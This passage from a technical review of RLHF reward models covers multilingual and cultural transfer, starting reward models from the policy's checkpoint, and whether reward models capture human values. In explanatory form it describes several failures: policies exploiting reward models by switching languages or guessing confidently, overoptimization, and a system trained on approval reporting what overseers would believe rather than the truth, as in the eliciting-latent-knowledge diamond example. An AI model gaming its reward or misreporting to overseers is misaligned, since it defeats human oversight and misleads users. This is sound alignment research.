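| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

Models trained on English labels scored higher overall in every language than models trained on labels in that language, but much of their lead came from the reasoning category. That category includes programs in Python, Java and Rust, which look much the same in a Chinese test as in an English one. Averaged over the other three categories, the English-trained models led by 2 to 5 points in Spanish and Italian and by less than 2 in Korean, and trailed by 2 to 3 in Chinese. On Chinese chat, the Llama model scored 54.7% with English labels and 68.7% with Chinese ones.

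Hong and colleagues explain the lead by how much training changed the hidden states. They stacked the hidden states of one passage in five languages into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the five vectors spread along different directions. If the largest singular value's share of the total is close to one, the vectors point in almost the same direction. Training on English labels left this share closest to its value in the original backbone, and training on Korean labels raised it the most. They conclude that training on non-English labels collapsed distinctions the backbone had made.

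The measure can't fully support this conclusion, because it compares only translations of the same passage. In the simplified picture above, a backbone with no language term c would give all five translations the same hidden state, and transfer would be perfect. A higher share could therefore mean that the languages merged, which should improve transfer, or that all texts became more alike, which should worsen it. Comparing different passages would distinguish these cases. The errors that machine translation adds to the training text could also explain both the lower accuracy and the larger changes.

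### Where multilingual transfer stands

The standard test is now *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a version of RewardBench that covers 23 languages, including English. The translations were made with Google Translate, and people removed items that translated badly. Explicit reward models scored more than 8% lower on average outside English, while prompted language models scored 3% lower. The best explicit model, URM, with 8 billion weights, scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

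Newer reward models do much better on this benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Skywork reward model with 27 billion weights scored 90.1% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts, where URM had averaged about 77%. According to *CroCo* (2026), a more recent Skywork model with only 8 billion weights also beats the original results.

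These scores are weak evidence of how reward models perform in languages with scarce training text. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the languages in *M-RewardBench* is low-resource. It introduces a benchmark for judging answers about images that includes Bengali and Kazakh. *Relic* (2025) notes that nearly all open reward models learned from preference data in high-resource languages and can give inaccurate rewards in other languages. It proposes putting a few examples in the reward model's prompt instead of retraining it.

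The best evidence on languages a model handles less well comes from decision models, which are closely related to reward models. A decision model is a language model fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several listed options, such as "harmful" and "not harmful" for a request. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three backbones on 24,000 items and compared their accuracy on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The table shows how many points of accuracy they lost in Tamil compared with English.

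| Backbone | Before fine-tuning | English items only | With 2,000 Tamil items | With 8,000 Tamil items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.3 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.4 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

Most of the accuracy loss was present before fine-tuning. All three backbones were about equally accurate in English, so English results did not predict the difference between them in other languages. Full fine-tuning did no better than LoRA. The backbone does not make a large loss inevitable, though, since two decision models that other developers built on Qwen3.5 lose only 4.6 points in Tamil. Their training data is not public.

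Skills learned in English did carry over to another language. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on English items for four tasks it had not been trained on before, its accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 55.7% to 84.3%, although the data contained no Tamil mathematics. But its accuracy at judging whether a Tamil passage was relevant to a question fell from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its accuracy on the same task in English changed by less than 3 points. Training on English can therefore damage an ability in another language without much change in English test results.

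### Scores that shift with the language

A reward model can also rank answers accurately while its scores shift from one language to another, as the language term in the algebra allows. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four public reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher for languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81), and English had the lowest average.

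A reward model can rank answers correctly in two languages but give higher scores in one of them, which matters when developers accept answers above a fixed score. On safety prompts, one Skywork model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With one threshold for all languages, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones were accepted. In one pair that the model ranked correctly in both languages, the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to raise its reward by switching languages.

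Correcting each language's scores by a constant reduced the differences in acceptance by 61% on average. Under the simplified picture, a constant would remove the differences entirely. The other 39% remained because translation raises some answers' scores more than others.

It is only partly clear why scores differ between languages. Languages whose text was harder for the backbone to predict received higher scores, but the language itself still helped predict scores after the researchers controlled for this difficulty. Within a single language, the relationship often reversed. Among chat answers, harder-to-predict text mostly received lower scores.

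### From one kind of task to another

Reward models sometimes transfer less well to a new subject in the same language than to a new language. For instance, the explicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on chat labels were close to chance on one set of mathematics problems. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested such transfer in *Generalization Analogies* by training reward models on one dataset and evaluating them on another, for 69 combinations. Their main backbone was LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model trained only to predict text, which they tuned with LoRA.

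Reward models handled many large changes of subject well. One trained on Python problems picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles written out as text, scored 75% on much harder ones. Other changes, such as from easy to hard programming problems or from English to Spanish answers, went badly enough that the researchers included them in GENIES, their benchmark of 15 difficult pairings of training and test data.

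Clymer and colleagues tested whether the reward models had succeeded by judging if an answer follows the instruction. They built cases in which the obedient answer sounds less like ordinary text than the disobedient one. One simplified prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and says not to use capital letters, but adds that the reader would get $100 for using them. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher in cases like this. They also scored common misconceptions above true answers, and accurate answers above inaccurate ones when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccuracy.

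The trained reward models agreed with the correct labels on 66% of the test pairs, and on 70% with a simple rule that picks whichever answer the original language model assigns a higher probability. Good transfer from Python to history is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept, because good answers in both subjects also tend to be more probable than bad ones.

It is less clear how the reward models came to prefer probable text. The labels set the sign of the score and could have taught this preference, since choosing the more probable response was also right for most training pairs. If so, the reward models should have copied this rule's mistakes most often when the rule had worked best in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training more easily picks up properties that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable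 tone. This explanation fits the algebra of the reward head, in which strongly represented properties start with more influence, but they call their evidence for it weak.

Larger models did better when the subject changed a lot, but not on the constructed cases, and they made more of the same mistakes as the simple rule. More pretraining and more parameters alone did not help the models find the labels' intended meaning, at least between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

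The researchers also tried methods that read a direction from the hidden states of the unchanged backbone. The best one, mass mean shift, subtracts the average hidden state of bad answers from that of good ones. On GENIES, its improvement over the simple rule was 12% of what the model was capable of. LoRA's improvement was 4%, and the ceiling was 48%. When training and test pairs came from the same dataset, LoRA was more accurate, at 94% against 86% for mass mean shift. Leaving the backbone unchanged helped somewhat with unfamiliar tasks, but on 6 of the 15 combinations even the best method was near chance or below it.

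### Another culture's norms

A reward model that gives an answer and its translation the same score passes a test of language transfer, but it may still be wrong about what is polite in one of the cultures. For example, both versions may advise a guest to open a gift at once, which is polite in some countries and rude in others.

Zhang and colleagues built CARB, a benchmark covering 10 cultures in which a reward model has to pick the culturally appropriate answer from four. The best scalar reward model averaged 73.0%, where chance is 25%. They also trained policies with 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural questions. The reward models' accuracy on *M-RewardBench* explained less than 10% of the differences between these policies, while their accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%.

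Another of their experiments tested what the scores respond to. They changed the cultural fact in an answer but kept the culture's name, which should change the score. Separately, they removed the culture's name, translated the answer or rephrased it, which should have little effect. Of five scalar reward models, only the best one responded more to the changed fact than to the surface changes.

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels about culture help. They generated social situations from 19 cultures, with each situation depending on an unstated norm. A language model given the norm graded possible answers, and its grades became preference labels. The researchers then fully fine-tuned Qwen3 models with an ordinary reward head on these labels. In the table, each reward model picks the best of 16 answers. NormCompass is the researchers' own test, graded from 1 to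 5, and CultureForest is a separate benchmark.

| Reward model | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| INF-ORM on Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP on Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP on Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 3.92 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models in the comparison picked worse answers than random choice would have. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork and CRISP models belong to the same model family and differ mainly in their training data, so the labels probably explain most of the gap between them. NormCompass somewhat favors CRISP because the same automatic grader produced CRISP's training labels and the test scores. CultureForest is graded separately, so it does not have this problem.

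The choice of reward model mattered even more in reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 policy with 4 billion weights started at 56.2 on CultureForest. Training with the Skywork model lowered that score to 24.0, although the policy's NormCompass score improved. Training with CRISP instead raised the CultureForest score to 57.6. The large drop with Skywork looks like overoptimization, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

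General preference labels evidently didn't lead these reward models to apply other cultures' norms. The backbones may still have encoded many of those norms from pretraining, in which case the new labels only had to train the reward models to use them in scoring. Yuan and colleagues tested only cultures that also appeared in their training data, so their results can't show whether this happened. Leaving out every label about one culture and then testing on that culture would help answer the question.

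### Telling a shared concept from a shared shortcut

Length is a shortcut that works in any language, so it could account for much of the transfer in the dialog data of Wu and colleagues. Their English reward model was as accurate on Spanish pairs as on English ones, ranking 68.4% of each correctly. A rule based only on length ranked 66.1% of the English pairs and 68.1% of the Spanish pairs correctly. The reward models did not rely on length alone, but they agreed with this rule on 72.6% of pairs, whereas two unrelated judges of the same accuracy would agree on 56.6%.

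Translated tests make this problem worse. A translation usually keeps the surface features of the better answer, such as greater length, a numbered list or an opening refusal. Language models' translations may also stay closer to the English wording than a person's would. Du and colleagues compared human and language-model translations of the same reading-comprehension questions and found an average accuracy of 94.1% with the human translations, 97.7% with the language model's and 98.8% in English. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, the figures were 81.2%, 87.1% and 91.2%. In both cases, the language model's translations hid more than half of the gap between English and the human translations. Hong and colleagues used machine translations for both their training pairs and their test pairs.

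A better test would use prompts and answers written by native speakers, with labels from native raters. The two answers in each pair should have the same length and format, and in some pairs the worse answer should be more fluent. A reward model that relies on fluency would score below chance on those pairs, as the GENIES models did on some of the constructed cases.

As another control, researchers could train a reward model on the same English labels but start from a network that never learned Korean. Its accuracy on Korean pairs must come from length, formatting, code, names and other things that need no Korean. Only the additional accuracy of a reward model whose backbone did learn Korean would count as evidence of shared meaning. Hong and colleagues examined the token vectors of two small models pretrained mainly on English, OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, but they reported no reward models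 built on them.

One can also train a reward model on English pairs labeled purely by length. If it does almost as well in Korean as a model trained on real preferences, the Korean result is weak evidence that a preference for helpfulness transferred.

The most direct control is to use only English text to find the direction that tracks, say, factual correctness, then remove it from the hidden states of Korean answers and measure how their scores change. If the score gap between correct and incorrect Korean answers shrinks as much as the English gap does when the same direction is removed from English answers, and removing a direction for length does not have the same effect, the reward model is using one representation of correctness for both languages.

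## Starting the reward model from the policy's own checkpoint

A reward model can score a factual claim by whether it is true only if its backbone has learned the relevant facts. Some developers therefore start the reward model from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as the policy. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built reward models from checkpoints of its Llama 2 chat model by replacing the unembedding matrix with a reward head.

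Their reason was that the reward model then has the same knowledge as the chat model. They argued that if the two had different information, the reward model might favor hallucinations, plausible statements that a model has made up. They report no experiment comparing this choice with another. Stanford's lecture slides *Reward Models* give the same reason, but leave open whether to start from the pretrained model, the supervised fine-tuned model or one already trained with RLHF.

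### What the two networks share

If θ₀ stands for the weights of the checkpoint, the two networks after training are

policy = θ₀ + Δ₁ and reward model backbone = θ₀ + Δ₂

At first, the same text produces the same hidden states in the policy and the reward model. Preference labels then determine the change in the reward model's weights, Δ₂, and reinforcement learning determines the change in the policy's, Δ₁. While the policy trains, the reward model scores its text without access to its hidden states or token probabilities. The answer "1931" therefore gets the same score whether the policy knew it or made a lucky guess.

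A fact stored in the reward model's weights also may not affect its scores. Training makes the score depend on truth only if the labels favor true answers over false ones often enough, and raters in a hurry may not check whether an answer is true.

Although the reward model and the policy started from the same weights, Touvron and colleagues kept collecting preference labels in weekly batches, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes and produces answers unlike those in the training pairs.

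### When only one network has the fact

Suppose a user asks when a small town's bridge opened, which was in 1931. The policy has learned this and gives a plain, correct answer 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it gives a livelier answer with the year 1928. The reward model hasn't learned the year, so it scores the answers only on style, giving the plain one 1.0 and the lively one 1.6.

With a penalty on policy drift, the best policy for these scores is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If β is 0.2, the odds of the wrong answer become

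(0.2 / 0.8) · exp(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 5

The policy now gives the wrong year 83% of the time, although the checkpoint it started from had learned the right one. If the reward model had also learned the year and added 2 points for a true answer, the policy would give the wrong year about 0.02% of the time.

In the reverse case, the reward model has learned the year the bridge opened and the policy hasn't. The policy can output one of ten plausible years or "I don't know". If the right year scores 2, and a wrong year and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess scores 0.2 on average. Training therefore favors guessing, even though the reward model always distinguishes the right year from the wrong ones. With enough attempts, the policy may learn when this bridge opened, but on questions about other bridges, it is more likely to have learned only to name a year with confidence.

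In general, guessing pays when

p · R_right + (1 − p) · R_wrong > R_admit

where p is the probability that the guess is right and the three R's are the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

An experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) fits this rule. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions with four options. The reward came from the answer key, so it was always correct. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess averaged −1.75. The policy guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, but increasingly declined when that scored 0.

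So a better-informed reward model need not cause hallucinations if it scores an honest "I don't know" high enough. Many reward models may score it too low, given that Fein and colleagues found a penalty for expressing uncertainty.

### Shared weights are not enough

Kang and colleagues also trained reward models, starting both the policy and every reward model from Llama 2 7B. They expected a fine-tuned network to respond to unfamiliar inputs by defaulting to whatever prediction gave the lowest loss on the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

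The first test of this used reward models that classify short answers as correct or incorrect. In one training set, all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, and in the other, all were incorrect. On new unfamiliar questions, the reward model trained on the first set tended to score every answer as correct, while the one trained on the second tended to score every answer as incorrect.

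The larger experiment used biographies and plot summaries of films and books. One reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, and the other from answers to the same prompts written by Llama 2 7B. An automatic fact-checker with access to outside sources scored these answers, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true is therefore worth 5p − 3 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 60%.

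GPT-3.5 can state many true facts that Llama 2 7B has never learned. Suppose that 80% of the claims in its answers that are unfamiliar to Llama are true. If a reward model can't check these claims, its best score for each is +1. If only 30% of the unfamiliar claims in Llama's own answers are true, the best score for each is −1.5. The same backbone could learn to reward unfamiliar claims or to penalize them, depending on which model wrote the training answers.

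The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar topics, while the one trained on Llama's answers did not. The table shows the average share of true claims in the answers of the policies trained with each reward model.

| Training of the policy | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
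| Plus reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's answers | 64% | 80% |

Both reward models met the condition in the Llama 2 rationale, but one still rewarded invented facts. Matching the training answers to the policy helped a lot, although part of the improvement may come from style, because Llama's answers also resembled the policy's in other ways. Kang and colleagues didn't train a reward model with a different backbone on Llama's answers, so we can't tell from their results how much the shared weights helped.

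Another experiment with a shared checkpoint supports the same conclusion. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* describes five reward models that all started from the policy, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The ArmoRM reward model stood in for human raters. The five reward models differed in the share of training prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback.

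| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Ranking accuracy on the policy's answers | Ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model started as a copy of the policy, but without training pairs from the policy, it was only about 9 points better than chance at ranking the policy's answers.

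In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness using real human judgments. They built both networks on Llama 2 7B and trained them on questions and answers from StackExchange. When they compared answers from two of their policies to 1,000 questions, the reward model's preferences differed from people's on about 40% of the pairs. Some of this must be ordinary human disagreement, since the InstructGPT raters disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. But when Lu, Shen and colleagues removed the questions that had caused disagreement and repeated the reinforcement learning, the policy improved.

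According to Stanford's slides, reward models trained on one policy's answers are bad at evaluating other language models' answers and good human writing. They may also score the policy's answers much higher than human ones.

### Lineage in reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* provides the most direct recent test of how a reward model's lineage matters, with 17 PPO runs. Every run trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. Some reward models started from this checkpoint or a later stage of Tulu 3, and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. The table also shows how the policy did before PPO when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from it. The two right-hand columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.

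| Reward model's backbone | Labels | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised stage | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu 3, supervised stage | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3, final stage | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–52.4 | 59.8–59.9 |
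| Tulu 3, supervised stage | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and reward models from its own lineage raised its score to around 60. Llama-based reward models trained on the same labels, with the same learning rate and number of passes, had better benchmark scores but raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points. A Tulu-based reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2. Reward models built on the final stage of Tulu 3 did almost as well as those built on the policy itself, so the exact checkpoint mattered little.

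Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain this result, even though the result seems to support the Llama 2 rationale. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B, so they share nearly everything they learned in pretraining and differ in the training that followed. The Llama-based reward models were also better at picking the best of the policy's 16 answers, so they could judge what it wrote at the start, and the trouble appeared only when the policy trained on their scores.

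The prompts had a smaller effect, shown in the last row of the table. Skywork's preference data uses different prompts from the PPO runs, and reward models trained only on that data did worse in PPO even when they started from the policy's checkpoint.

### An explanation without knowledge

Picking the best of 16 answers uses only their ranking, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyzes these gaps through the reward variance, which for one prompt is

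variance = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two answers drawn from the policy. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the variance is low and the policy has little to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

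The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to answer A and another only to answer B, and both answers are excellent. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second, even if neither reward model is wrong about anything.

In experiments with four public reward models and several policies, which reward model improved the answers most depended on the policy. High reward variance did not guarantee better answers. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance with every policy, and its scores rose the most, but the answers did not improve to match.

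Low variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models did well at picking answers but poorly in PPO. The resulting policies ended close to where they had started, as expected if they had learned slowly. Overoptimization could also have left them there, and *RewardBench 2* doesn't separate the two explanations. The scale of the scores may also matter, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty on drift. But when the researchers repeated the Llama-based runs with a penalty about a third smaller, the gap remained.

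### Using a larger or different reward model

A larger model from the same family has usually learned most of what a smaller policy has learned, and more, so the first bridge case is less likely and the reverse case is more likely. Touvron and colleagues found that larger reward models were generally more accurate when trained on a similar number of labels.

Touvron and colleagues also departed from their own rationale. For part of the training, they had their 70-billion-parameter chat model write several answers to each prompt, kept the ones that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned their smaller chat models on them. This trained the smaller models to write statements that the larger model may have known to be true but that they could only imitate. The researchers left studying the effects to future work.

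InstructGPT instead used a reward model far smaller than its largest policy. The reward model must have lacked many of the policy's facts, yet raters liked the results. A knowledge mismatch is therefore not always ruinous, at least when most prompts don't depend on obscure facts.

Always using the policy's checkpoint also means giving up the choice of backbone and the gains in benchmark accuracy that Ahrabian and colleagues found from it. Given the PPO results above, some of those gains may not improve the policy. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model. This also makes PPO easier to implement, since it is harder when the two models have different tokenizers. All 17 runs used reward models with the policy's tokenizer for that reason.

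### Shared blind spots

Suppose the checkpoint has wrongly learned that the bridge opened in 1928. The policy states this date with confidence, and the reward model starts out with the same mistake. Giving unfamiliar claims a low default score doesn't help, because this claim is familiar to both networks. The labels can correct the reward model on this bridge if a rater checks the date, but they can't supply the opening date of every other bridge.

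Suppose the policy has the right answer to 70 of 100 factual questions. A reward model started from the same checkpoint has the right answer to roughly the same 70. A reward model with a different backbone might also have 70 right answers but share only 60 of them with the policy. It could then catch the policy's errors on 10 questions and misjudge its correct answers on another 10. Which choice is better depends on the size of these groups and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

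Missed errors also make selection less useful. If a share a of the policy's answers is right, and the judge accepts a share t of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that is right is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and the reward model accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 82%. If the reward model shares the policy's blind spots and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, accuracy rises only to 69%.

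Direct evidence about reward heads is limited. *RewardBench 2* reports a test in which reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held regardless of the preference data they were trained on. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether reward models also favor their base model's mistakes.

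Studies of prompted judges, which have no reward head, do measure mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions across nine benchmarks. Accuracy improved most when models checked solutions from other model families and least when they checked their own. When the judge and solver came from different families, the judge accepted more wrong solutions if the two models' solutions were more alike.

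The result for self-checking may also be weak partly because the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already checked their work while solving, in 96% and 73% of their outputs respectively, which left less for a second check to find.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a stricter comparison on questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without being told which model had written them. Even after allowing for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each model's errors were, judges were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble finding errors in its own mathematics than in that of the other two models tested. This is weaker evidence, because strong models' errors were generally harder to find.

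*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tests the closest parallel to a reward head, a probe that predicts from hidden states whether a model's answer is wrong. The study focuses on errors that a model repeats every time it is asked. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a second model's hidden states improved on the ordinary probe, even when the second model had only 3 billion weights. At equal size, a Llama model helped more than another Qwen model, and within a family, larger models helped more. Some errors were evidently easier to detect in another model's hidden states than in those of the model that made them.

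None of these judges or probes was a reward model trained on preference labels, and such training could remove some shared errors. Differences in pretraining still affect reward models after this training, though. Eisenstein and colleagues built reward models from different pretraining runs, and the models made partly different mistakes.

The type of task also matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that judging helped most with problems such as Sudoku and mathematics, where a solution is easier to check than to find. A copy of the policy can catch many errors in these problems by working through the solution, although a reward head has to do this in a single pass. A copy adds little when checking recalled facts, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

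Researchers could measure both effects by taking two models with different pretraining and testing all four pairings of policy and reward model backbone. They would train the reward models on the same labels and sort the test questions by which of the two pretrained models could answer them. Under the Llama 2 rationale, mixed pairings should do worse on questions that only the policy's pretrained model could answer. If shared blind spots matter more, mixed pairings should produce fewer false statements on questions that only the reward model's backbone could answer.

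## Whether RLHF already points a policy at the model's own concepts

Some researchers are optimistic that RLHF already points language models at human values, and does so with fairly few labels. They reason that a pretrained network already represents much of what people value, so a reward head only has to select that representation, and reinforcement learning then makes the policy pursue it.

The conclusion depends on four claims:

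1. The backbone represents something close to what raters value.
2. The head reads that property and not a correlate of it.
3. The score keeps tracking the property when a policy trains to raise it.
4. The policy, a separate network that receives only the score, comes to pursue the same property.

Any of them can be false even if the ones before it are true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, should give the conclusion only a 41% chance.

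### The case that values come with pretraining

Beren Millidge made the optimistic case in 2024, in reply to the idea that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. In a common disaster scenario, an AI starts with roughly the right goals, but small flaws in them become ruinous as it grows more capable. Millidge thinks alignment is more likely to generalize further than capabilities, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He argues that people write a great deal about what they value, so a network that learns to predict their text also learns their values with almost no extra training. A simple function of its hidden states, even a linear layer, then works well as a reward.

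Millidge adds three supporting points: a reward model can be conservative and rate anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas an agent has to explore; checking a proof is easier than finding one; and small children know what they want long before they can get it.

Some of this has good support, such as the route puzzle of Razin and colleagues, in which a model learned to judge routes without being able to write a valid one. The argument from the head's small size is weaker, because standard practice trains the whole backbone too. Reward models aren't automatically cautious either. A reward head outputs one number with no measure of confidence, and Kang and colleagues found that a reward model can give unfamiliar claims a high score by default if its training answers led it to. The comparison with children seems to support a different claim, since a child's wants don't come from reading about other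 people's.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses the problem of writing down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, had long described this as hard. Human values are complex, and a powerful optimizer might do great damage if its goal leaves one of them out. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated this with the broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron.

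Barnett argues that GPT-4 made this part of the problem look easier because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. People could also see its judgments, so they could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as a value function. A year later, Barnett restated the point more simply, saying that language models generally don't take instructions in the disastrously literal way described in the old thought experiments.

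A reward model is close to the function Barnett describes, but it scores text rather than outcomes, so it can give a high score to a plan that reads well but would go badly.

### Representing values and being moved by them

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues there replied that they had never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system could predict what people say about right and wrong, so its success at this is weak evidence of what it will do.

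The distinction is sound. A con artist needs to understand well what the victim values. Something similar happens on a small scale in the reward model ArmoRM, whose backbone held information that its original head did not use.

Barnett accepts the distinction and says GPT-4 may not care about human values. The disagreement is about what MIRI used to believe. Barnett argues that its researchers presented both specifying the right goal and getting an AI to pursue it as hard problems, so progress on the first should make them more optimistic overall. That follows, but how much more optimistic depends on how much of the difficulty lay in the first problem. Barnett roughly summarizes MIRI's position as the view that pointing an AI in any chosen direction is about 99% of the work, in which case solving the rest completely would change little.

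The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgments ordinary people make when asked, while some of the critics mean what people would want after long reflection with much better information. Pretraining text contains plenty of evidence about people's ordinary judgments but much less about what they would want after such reflection, and preference labels measure only the ordinary judgments.

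The first of the four claims is about what raters value, so it needs only the weaker sense. It is probably true for everyday qualities such as helpfulness, since Wen and colleagues recovered helpfulness judgments from a network that had seen no preference labels. It is less clear for values on which backbones differ, such as freedom and love, which Christian and colleagues found at the top of different models' rankings.

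### What a rater approves and what is good

Suppose a backbone represents both how good an answer is and how good a rater would think it is. The two rank most pairs the same way, so most labels fit a head that reads goodness as well as one that reads approval. The two rankings differ when an answer has a flaw the rater misses.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond, and people judge its performance from a camera image. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may have information that the diamond is gone. A system trained on people's judgments could still learn to report what the image would lead a person to believe.

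Training may actually favor approval. Take 10,000 labeled pairs in which raters have missed a flaw and chosen the worse answer 300 times. Suppose one head always puts the better answer 3 points ahead, and another always puts the answer the rater approved 3 points ahead. Their total Bradley–Terry losses are

goodness: 9,700 × 0.049 + 300 × 3.049 ≈ 1,390

approval: 10,000 × 0.049 ≈ 490

The approval head fits the data much better than a head that reads goodness if raters' mistakes follow a pattern, because the labels record approval. If the mistakes are random, no feature can predict them, and a head can do no better than read goodness. Raters do make systematic mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' raters, for example, rewarded copied sentences, which were quick to check. A more capable backbone doesn't remove the problem, because a network that predicts people better also represents their mistakes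 better.

Defenders of the optimistic view can reasonably answer that a head learns strongly represented properties first, and that quality may be far more prominent in the hidden states than raters' many blind spots. A head trained on few labels might then track quality and pick up the blind spots only as labels accumulate. If so, more labels could make a reward model agree better with raters but judge quality less well. However, prominence doesn't always favor the intended property. The reward models of Clymer and colleagues often scored probable-sounding text above text that followed the instruction.

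Another approach is to look for truth in the hidden states without asking raters. Contrast-Consistent Search turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with "no", and trains a probe p on the network's hidden states with the loss

loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes a probe that gives both 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. The formula uses no labels. Its drawback is that properties other than truth also have this structure. One is what most people would answer, which is also yes for one statement and no for the other.

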